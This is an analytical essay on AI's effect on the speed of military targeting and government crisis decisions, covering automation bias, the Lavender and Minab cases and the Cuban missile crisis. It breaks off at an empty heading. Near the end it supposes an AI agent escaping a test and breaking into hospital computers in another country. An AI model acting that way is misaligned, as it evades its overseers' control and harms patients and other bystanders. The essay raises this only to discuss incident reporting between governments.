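Target development is slow partly because commands keep their own copies of the same spreadsheets and slides, and staff have to reconcile them. A planner with last night's copy may also send an aircraft to bomb a site that new information has since moved from the target list to the no-strike list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a shared system to speed up target development as Maven did for artillery, but they do not estimate by how much.

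They are more specific about allocation, working out which aircraft go where, in what order, and with which tankers and escorts. Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS solve similar problems every day with scheduling algorithms. Software could draft a schedule in minutes, and with review and revision the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. The final order needs call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times for every aircraft. Producing it would become almost automatic, but people would still need time to review and approve it.

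The study does not give a new total, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If allocation took three hours and the final order took one, the 72-hour cycle would shrink by 14 to 20 hours, to between 52 and 58, making it about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Producing the target list faster would save more time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would accelerate steps that take up 60 of the 72 hours, but that figure counts the overlap between two stages twice. The steps run from 60 hours before flying to 12 hours before, a span of 48 hours. Even if they took no time, 24 hours would remain, and the cycle would be three times as fast.

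Half of those 24 hours go on settling the objectives. The other half fall between the order and the first flights. The study does not explain what fills them, but aircrews presumably need the time to plan their missions and rest, and ground crews to load fuel and weapons. Some of the work between settling the objectives and issuing the order would also stay slow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose the right weapon for each target and plan the attack in detail. They think this still requires experienced people. To save time, squadrons already promise a set number of aircraft a day with a general-purpose load. When a target needs something else, the headquarters and the squadron have to go through a round of conversations.

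The larger benefit may come from making late changes to a plan. The target list closes 36 hours before flying, and adding a target after that can disrupt the whole schedule, because an aircraft taken from one mission leaves escorts and tankers in the wrong place. Planners hold back a few aircraft for urgent targets, but not enough for dozens. One of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, repeatedly lose patience with waiting days to hit targets already on file. Software that could rework the schedule in minutes would let a commander add such targets to the next day's order. That could cut the delay for those targets by days, even if the full cycle still took 72 hours.

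A headquarters could also use the saved time to check its work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest this for ammunition supply, their other case, where faster planning would leave more time to review plans and explore alternatives. They also see a risk that leaders, impressed by the software, will underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgements need.

### Data that the software cannot reach

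Most of the software for a faster air tasking cycle already exists in some form, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They consider the main obstacle to be access to data, especially data about a military's own forces. American headquarters can see where their units are in near-real time, but often can't see which aircraft are fit to fly, which weapons are in which depot, or what each pilot has qualified to do. Individual units keep this information in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks, and tend to regard it as routine administration.

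One example is a target that calls for a particular long-range missile. The software finds a squadron with two suitable jets and two free pilots, but pilots need a specific qualification to fire this missile, and the squadron keeps those records itself. Because the software lacks this data, someone has to ask the squadron whether the pilots are qualified. This unintended human step delays a schedule that took seconds to compute.

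The same problem affects ammunition. Maven helps artillery units fire more quickly, so they also use up their ammunition faster. Planning a resupply depends on each unit's reports of what it has left, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Unless these reports improve, faster targeting will mostly make units run out sooner.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, described a similar problem at a conference in September 2025. He said incompatible data formats were among his toughest problems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Secrecy rules add to the delay, because networks at different levels of classification cannot freely exchange files, so staff revise separate copies. The DASH experiments avoided these restrictions by using unclassified stand-ins for the real data.

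Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the remaining barriers are mostly bureaucratic. Units that have looked after their own records for years worry that outsiders will misread the records or find mistakes in them. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every part of the department to list its data and explain how others can access it. A Pentagon review had called for better data sharing twenty years earlier.

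## What happens when approvals cannot keep up with targets

When software proposes more strikes than staff can check, a queue forms, and in a war staff are under strong pressure to clear it by checking less. The evidence on how people respond comes from officers who have used such systems, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and experiments on how readily people accept a machine's advice.

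### What it takes to approve a strike

Approval starts with someone confirming that the object matches its description on file and has a military use. For a fixed site, the file may be years old. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* describes the American procedure for such cases, in which intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify older data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

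A legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with the law of war, and British doctrine adds a policy adviser. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the lawyer's question is "could we" and the policy adviser's is "should we?" A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs. Summers points out that no fixed rule resolves the policy question, so it is probably harder to hurry than the legal one.

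Staff also estimate how many civilians the strike is likely to harm, given the weapon, the time of day and what stands nearby. Finally, a commander weighs that harm against the military gain and authorises or refuses the strike. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI.

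The later checks all depend on the identification. If the file describes the target as a naval barracks, the lawyer assesses an attack on a barracks, and the staff estimate how many civilians are likely to be near one. A wrong identification can therefore pass every later check, even if people do the checks carefully. The commander is even further from the evidence. Talbert (2026) notes in *The Triage Trap* that in American practice, the analyst who finds an urgent target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. That separation adds a second opinion, but a commander with many targets to approve may see only a summary of each.

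### Three ways to clear a backlog

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, predicted how officers would behave when decisions reached them faster than they could make them. The title refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. They hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up.

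Officers could ask for help, but in heavy fighting everyone else would be overloaded too. Giving up goes against military culture, so Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise.

One way officers improvise is by bundling, or approving a group of the machine's recommendations with a single decision, which leaves them knowing less about each one. Hill and Gerras argue that an officer who does this is really on the loop, even if the organisation still claims to have a human in the loop. Bundling is older than AI; the air commander's daily targeting briefing is an example. It is less harmful when other people have already examined each target on the list.

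Officers may also accept the software's recommendations without the scrutiny that procedure requires, so the software ends up making decisions it was only supposed to inform.

Hill and Gerras also give the example of officers who change the system's settings without permission. An officer could lower the priority of some decisions, extend the time allowed for them, ask for summaries instead of full evidence, or let the machine handle more cases alone. Each change eases the pressure on the officer but may cause trouble elsewhere. A summary can omit a fact that should have stopped a strike, and a delayed decision can upset the timing of other units. A superior who looks only at the length of the queue sees an improvement. Hill and Gerras warn that such workarounds tend to become routine because they seem to solve an urgent problem.

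The essay is a forecast based on general psychology and two quotations from users of an Israeli targeting system. It includes no measurements of how often officers do any of this. It also assumes that people cannot slow the flow of decisions. That is true on a ship under missile attack, but the side that starts an air campaign usually chooses the date and the number of targets for each day. If its reviewers are overloaded, their own commanders ordered that pace and could have set a slower one.

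Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a different problem, which he calls the triage trap. The software filters out the alternative targets before the commander sees them, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one that remains. In automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software favours it. Telling commanders to be more sceptical does little to fix the triage trap, because they never see the other options.

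He gives an example from a training exercise in which an AI system watched a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system ranked that camera's footage below other, more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognized him by his uneven walk, but had a reason to look only because another sensor had suggested that he was no longer in the building.

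### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known testimony about overloaded reviewers comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender is a decision support system that searches large databases and recommends people as possible targets.

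Hill and Gerras quote two of its users. One said the targets never ended: "You have another 36,000 waiting." The other reported spending 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds each, even 100 reviews would have taken the second officer only 33 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the officer could have spent several minutes on each target. The short reviews may have come from trust in the system, or from what superiors expected, as much as from the length of the queue.

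The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what analysts are supposed to do and the officers were describing what they did.

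Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and says his argument does not depend on it.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case resembles Hill and Gerras's third response, except that the commanders themselves chose the setting. Accepting lower confidence also lengthens the target list, giving reviewers more to check. Without records of how long reviews took and how many targets analysts rejected, outsiders cannot tell whether a 20-second review was normal.

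### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

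Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. Oman Observer, however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be accurate if "generating" a target includes finding an existing record and moving it up the list.

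A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the approvals may have been slower, because staff normally prepare targets for the opening day of a planned campaign in advance. No public count shows how many of the thousand were ready before the attack, how many were added in the final days, or how many came up after the bombing started.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. It reports that in earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list, partly because they assessed whether each target served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds, from the same Bloomberg reporting, that the Trump administration's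 order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. At least some of the pressure on reviewers therefore came from their own government's deadline, before the attack began.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack.

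The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes what American intelligence could have known. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database.

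The United States had about seven years to correct the original mistake, so that mistake had nothing to do with speed. Speed mattered at the end, when the last checks could still have caught it. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm mitigation teams, which map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site.

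The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Nor is there evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some inconsistencies.

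If that account is right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the file was current, but the software did not yet check for that. In January, six weeks before the strike, Talbert had written that "The AI already checked that" was one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

The Minab strike might have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy's old address. Maven seems to have reduced the human attention the Minab file received before approval. An analyst who spends hours on a target list has more chances to open a recent image and notice a football pitch.

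All of this rests on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published the inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on a need to examine failures going back years. By October, according to The Straits Times, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. 72news.ru's *Houthis attack an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Russian news item relaying an article in The Atlantic, indicates that the Pentagon had still not given the causes by 22 November. A UN-backed mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

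### Who made the final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information, and that humans always make the final decision on what to attack and when. Hegseth similarly told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions." The reporting on Minab does not contradict either statement.

Both statements would be true even if a commander had approved the school as a target after only glancing at a list. They establish who held the authority, but not how long that person had to decide, what evidence was on the screen or how often anyone refused.

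Critics raised this problem in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control over decisions that AI makes possible. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

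The testimony is therefore a reasoned warning from outsiders. Time-stamped logs would be better evidence of whether the humans at Central Command really do decide, since they could show how long each reviewer had a file open and what share of proposals reviewers turned down.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as Central Command staff reportedly did at Minab. Experiments can measure these errors more precisely than testimony can, but their conditions are far from those of war.

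Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants gave a first answer in an aircraft identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can reveal too much trust, when someone drops a correct answer because of bad advice, and too little, when someone keeps a wrong answer despite good advice.

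The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

This finding could be a problem for the Pentagon, whose AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Staff who have just received a new model may know enough to trust it without knowing where it fails. But the experiment measured people's general background in AI, so it does not show that experienced users judge like beginners again with each new release.

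Soldiers may also behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Their training may explain this, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

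The comparison is mildly reassuring. However, the cadets were volunteers from an introductory course who took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. They had no backlog to clear, no tired colleagues and no general waiting for the list. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as established that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, and did not set out to test this again.

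Reviews of other fields also suggest that expertise helps. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who tend to work as fast as they can. Three others tested experts on work like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. A lack of incentive to check may therefore explain much of the bias in the earlier experiments.

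Targeting officers may also approve a target because questioning it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default.

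More accurate software should propose fewer wrong targets, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct targets has little reason to expect the next one to be a school. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors from automation bias, or relying too much on automation, with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

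People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, misidentified it. Slower decisions and more human judgement do not always protect civilians, so reviewers need a way to tell which proposals to doubt.

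Hill and Gerras mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be more robotic and less capable of complex thought when an algorithm had selected them than when a human analyst had. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with military targets, where the consequences would be far worse.

### Sped up, thinned out or bypassed

"Sped up" fairly describes the work before approval. When software only saves staff from moving information between systems by hand, the person who approves the target loses nothing.

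Human review seems mostly to have become less thorough. In the testimony about Lavender's use in Gaza, a person still approved each target, but one officer's review was only a formality by then. In the Iran campaign, the pace left less time for checks, and some staff left part of the checking to Maven. The evidence is stronger for Iran than for Gaza because it comes from officials familiar with an official inquiry, though that inquiry has not been published.

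The civilian harm team never looked at Minab, and whatever review the file did receive failed to get the evidence of a school into the targeting database. The commander's authorisation remained in place, as Cooper says. Public debate tends to focus on that last step, but in this case the checks that were skipped or failed came earlier, in work that a commander would normally assume someone had done.

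Hill and Gerras conclude from how overloaded officers are likely to behave that humans will not be able to keep direct control in high-intensity war, and that weapons which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Minab only weakly supports this, because the school would have been in the same place a week later, and dropping one doubtful target from a list of a thousand would hardly have slowed the campaign.

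Talbert's approach fits the case better. He would let machines act quickly in missile defence, where a few seconds can determine who survives, but slow down planned strikes at the points where an error is irreversible. He suggests hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and requiring whoever authorises a strike to state in one sentence why the target qualifies now. He concedes that these measures take time and staff, and that people under pressure may follow them without thinking. Copying the sentence from the previous file, for example, would meet the requirement without protecting anyone.

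Less thorough checks make the whole loop faster because they shorten the human steps, which would otherwise limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. But that part of the gain did not need AI, since commanders could always have approved targets sooner by reading less about them.

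## How governments deliberate in a crisis, and why AI may slow them down

A strategic decision can take days even when everyone is in a hurry. A cabinet in a crisis usually has no standing rule that fits the case, and its ministries often disagree. It has to establish what happened, agree on a response and explain it to the legislature, allies and the adversary. Most of the delay comes from reading, arguing and waiting for replies. The exception is when nuclear missiles may already be in flight, which leaves a president only minutes to decide.

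### From the first report to an agreed paper

The first report of a crisis is usually incomplete and often partly wrong. A duty officer who receives a call from an embassy or an intercepted message has to decide whom to wake. In *Can humans survive a faster future?*, a World Economic Forum article by the RAND Corporation, former US secretary of state Antony Blinken recalls several violent attacks that people immediately labelled terrorism but that turned out to be something else. AI can gather, translate and compare early reports within minutes, but it can do little to shorten the wait for missing information, such as a witness's account or images from the next satellite pass.

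Staff then have to turn the report into papers that leaders can use. In American agencies, action officers write these papers and coordinate them across offices. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) divides their work into five stages and considers which parts AI should take over. He is a civilian planner at the Pentagon who has also worked in the White House and the intelligence agencies.

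| Stage | What happens | What AI could shorten | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A senior official sets a task | Starting tasks that fall due on a known date | Owning the task and answering for it |
| Assignment | Someone finds the right office for it | Nearly all of the routing | Tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis | The action officer frames the problem and breaks it into parts | Later digging, and criticism of the draft plan | The first framing of the problem |
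| Deliverable | The officer writes a paper, course of action or briefing | Drafting, and tailoring the text to its reader | Knowing what the organisation will accept and can pay for |
| Implementation | The officer follows the work until it is finished | Merging updates into one status report | Pressing others to act |

Canter describes a task that went wrong at every stage. A departing official had ordered staff to merge two streams of reporting into a new decision support tool by a fixed date. The order was weeks overdue when it reached Canter, because it had gone to several wrong offices and spent days at each. Software with access to organisation charts would have routed it much sooner. But the plan relied on technical infrastructure that did not exist, and no one was assigned to oversee it. Canter thinks AI would have improved the routing and the analysis without changing the outcome,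 and might have made a bad idea look more legitimate.

Canter expects a larger gain from doing the stages at the same time. One AI agent could flag an impossible task while another sketched the goals and a third alerted the offices with an interest in it. This would shorten the whole process, and people would still supervise the work. A bolder design might let the system leave some offices out if it estimated that a late decision would do more harm than an incompletely coordinated one. Canter would allow this only with software that follows explicit rules written by people. He acknowledges the political danger that an office that never saw the paper may well oppose it at the leaders' meeting, when there is less time to deal with the objection.

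Canter also warns that uneven automation would leave teams that depend on one another working at vastly different speeds. Suppose military planners finish their options in an hour, while diplomats need a day to hear from their embassies. Either the planners wait and the government gains nothing from their speed, or the leaders meet with three detailed military options and a single line about negotiation. Meeting early seems more dangerous, because the most fully developed option is the easiest to choose.

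Canter expects unclassified work to benefit from AI before classified work and work between agencies, partly because secret networks have no connection to outside systems. Crisis papers tend to be secret and shared between agencies, so they may be among the last to benefit. Canter gives no timings, and his article draws on one official's experience, but his account is consistent with the Air Force's trouble with separate networks and incompatible data.

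Before a paper goes to the leaders, the agencies have to agree on it, or at least on where they disagree. Software could compare six sets of comments and list the conflicts in seconds, which may be enough to settle a conflict over a word. But if the foreign ministry thinks a strike would start a war and the defence ministry thinks it would prevent one, somebody senior has to choose.

### Leaders, legislators and allies

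If fifteen people each speak for four minutes, a meeting takes an hour. AI can give them a better briefing beforehand, but they still have to listen to one another and perhaps change their minds. They also have to be available to meet, and a head of government may have to keep to a public schedule to avoid revealing the crisis.

Government lawyers also have to find a legal basis for the action, and software could shorten their search for precedents. Legislative votes are harder to speed up. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents have often used force without asking it first. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, so the first strikes can be over before legislators take part.

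In some crises the legislature takes part before the government acts. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the British government recalled Parliament, and on 29 August the House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. President Obama then decided to ask Congress for authority. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States reached a deal on removing Syria's chemical weapons. Faster legal advice would hardly have changed that timetable, because the two governments spent the time trying to persuade politicians.

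Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues in the university's *The Politics of Speed* that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow on purpose, to give people time to weigh consequences and to make decisions legitimate. He proposes "deliberate friction", meaning compulsory checks before automated systems can act in areas such as diplomacy and nuclear command. He offers no data for this argument, and slowness can also come from mistakes that add no legitimacy, such as a misrouted memo. Canter's kind of automation would remove that sort of delay without changing the vote.

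Allies can decide quickly when they already agree. NATO, whose members decide by consensus, invoked its mutual-defence clause on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The decision was conditional on the attack having come from abroad, and NATO confirmed it only on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. AI might have assembled that evidence sooner, but the allied governments would still have had to find it convincing.

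### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows how long each of these steps can take. The crisis is unusually well documented because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba on the morning of Sunday 14 October. Analysts identified the missiles on Monday. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard that evening but let President Kennedy sleep and told him on Tuesday morning. Image-recognition software could have removed much of this two-day delay. But AI would not have shortened the wait for the flight itself. No U-2 had flown over western Cuba for about five weeks before that Sunday, largely because officials feared losing one, and after Kennedy approved the flight on 9 October, cloud delayed it for several days.

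Kennedy called together about fifteen advisers, a group later known as the ExComm. At their first meeting, on Tuesday, he said, "We're going to take out these missiles." The open question seemed to be the size of the air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade that evening. Over the next two days several advisers turned against a surprise attack because it would kill Soviet soldiers and might provoke a Soviet move against West Berlin. Some compared it to Pearl Harbor.

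By Thursday night most of the group preferred a blockade, as Kennedy noted in a recording he made for himself. But on Friday the military chiefs urged him to attack, and Bundy supported an air strike. The advisers split into two teams, and each wrote a detailed plan for its preferred option. The teams then exchanged plans and criticised each other's work.

Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday afternoon, four days after the first meeting. On Sunday he asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the air strike, whether it would destroy every missile. Sweeney could promise to destroy only about 90 per cent of the missiles the Americans had found, and Kennedy kept to the blockade.

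The government then informed others, and much of this took little more than a day. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, flew to Paris with the photographs to brief President de Gaulle, while the American ambassador in London briefed the prime minister. Kennedy briefed congressional leaders about two hours before his televised speech on Monday evening. Some wanted an invasion, but he was not asking for their consent. On Tuesday the Organization of American States endorsed the blockade, which helped the administration defend it legally. The administration had already called the operation a "quarantine", because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The navy began enforcing it on Wednesday morning.

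About eight and a half days passed between the U-2 flight and the speech. If AI had eliminated the two days before Kennedy heard the news, the process would have been about 1.3 times as fast.

### What a faster process would have removed

In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that the group probably would not have chosen as prudently if it had had to act within the first 24 hours. The recordings support him, since they show that he was planning to attack on the first day. A finished strike plan on Tuesday afternoon would have strengthened an option the president already supported, before anyone had raised most of the objections to it.

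The same software could also have helped opponents of the strike. If it had calculated on Tuesday that about a tenth of the known missiles would survive, Kennedy might have moved away from the strike several days earlier. Brookings (2020), an American think tank, applies an idea from economics here: when a machine lowers the cost of one kind of work, the human work that goes with it becomes more valuable. AI does this for prediction, which makes judgement more valuable. Sweeney's 90 per cent was a prediction, but deciding whether to accept the remaining risk required judgement.

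The delay helped Kennedy mainly because he and his advisers used it to criticise their first idea, not because it gave them all the important facts. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could have hit an invasion force. The Americans learned of those warheads only decades later. An air strike might well have led to an invasion, and neither four days of debate nor faster analysis of the same photographs would have revealed the forces it would have faced.

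One well-known success, the Cuban missile crisis, is weak evidence that slow decisions are good. The delay also gave Soviet crews time to make more missiles ready to fire. Kennedy could deliberate in private for six days only because Moscow did not know he had found the missiles. Today a commercial satellite company or someone with a phone might publish the pictures first, and public pressure to respond would begin before the president's advisers met a second time.

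### What time pressure does to judgement

In a study published in 1965, the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the messages that European leaders wrote in the summer of 1914, in the weeks before the First World War. As stress grew, the leaders paid more attention to time and saw fewer options for themselves, but they thought their opponents still had room to choose. If leaders on both sides think this way, each side will expect the other to back down and neither will do so.

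Some of the time pressure in 1914 was deliberate. Austria-Hungary chose to give Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum. Software that helped Serbia draft its answer in an hour would not have given Austria-Hungary a reason to accept that answer.

Stress can make people decide hastily even when they have enough time. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students a set of decision problems on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Saving time elsewhere may therefore help leaders less than expected, because a frightened cabinet can settle on the first plan it hears even when it has time to consider others. But students in a laboratory are a poor model of a cabinet, and ministers have staff who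 can raise a neglected option again, much as Kennedy's two teams did.

Blinken's experience supports this. In the RAND article, he says that the acceleration of events will "increase the probability of bad decisions", and that the biggest risk in reacting quickly or trying to look strong is getting it wrong. This is one official's testimony from 2018, and it concerns social media and faster weapons more than AI. But he was describing the pressure to respond before anyone had checked the facts, and faster staff work does not remove that pressure. If the deadline is fixed, though, papers that arrive in an hour instead of a day give leaders more time to discuss them, provided they don't meet earlier because the papers are ready.

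### How long a message takes

In October 1962 even a private letter between the American and Soviet leaders took most of a day to arrive. On 26 October the American embassy in Moscow received a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The embassy had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections, and the last section reached Washington between eleven and twelve hours later. To send messages to Moscow, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a commercial telegraph company. He later recalled that a messenger on a bicycle collected his coded cables.

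The private letter suggested that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning, while the ExComm was discussing a reply, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The advisers had to work out whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government. Kennedy's written answer, sent that evening, accepted the first offer. His brother Robert privately told Dobrynin that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced his acceptance over the radio on Sunday, partly to save time.

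About 34 hours passed between the delivery of the first letter in Moscow and the dispatch of Kennedy's answer. Translation and transmission took roughly a third of that time, and modern networks and translation software could reduce that part to minutes. The rest was spent mostly on deciding what the letters meant and what to offer.

The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working at the end of August. The "hotline" used a pair of teleprinters, not telephones. The designers removed the delay in transmission but had each side write in its own language, which allowed careful translation and gave the reader time to consult before answering. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours.

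A direct link between governments is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined, although the technology for an instant conversation had existed for decades.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House made the same announcement but called the subject "Super Intelligence", its preferred name for AI.

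If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into hospital computers in another, the second government might mistake this for a deliberate attack and begin preparing a response. An early message from the first government could spare the second days of investigation, if it believed the message. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for such an alert.

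Triolo also said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff for the purpose. These requirements add human steps before the first alert, because a company has to notice the incident and admit to it, and an official has to decide that it passes the threshold. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the ordinary route may be too slow for the worst cases.

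By mid-November little of this was public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on 27 November.

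The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place within the two countries' trade talks, with Bessent leading the American side, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials may be well placed to discuss AI companies, but in a military crisis they would have to pass any warning to defence ministries and leaders. Unless the two governments arrange and practise this in advance, passing the warning on could take longer than sending it from one government to the other.

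### The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan

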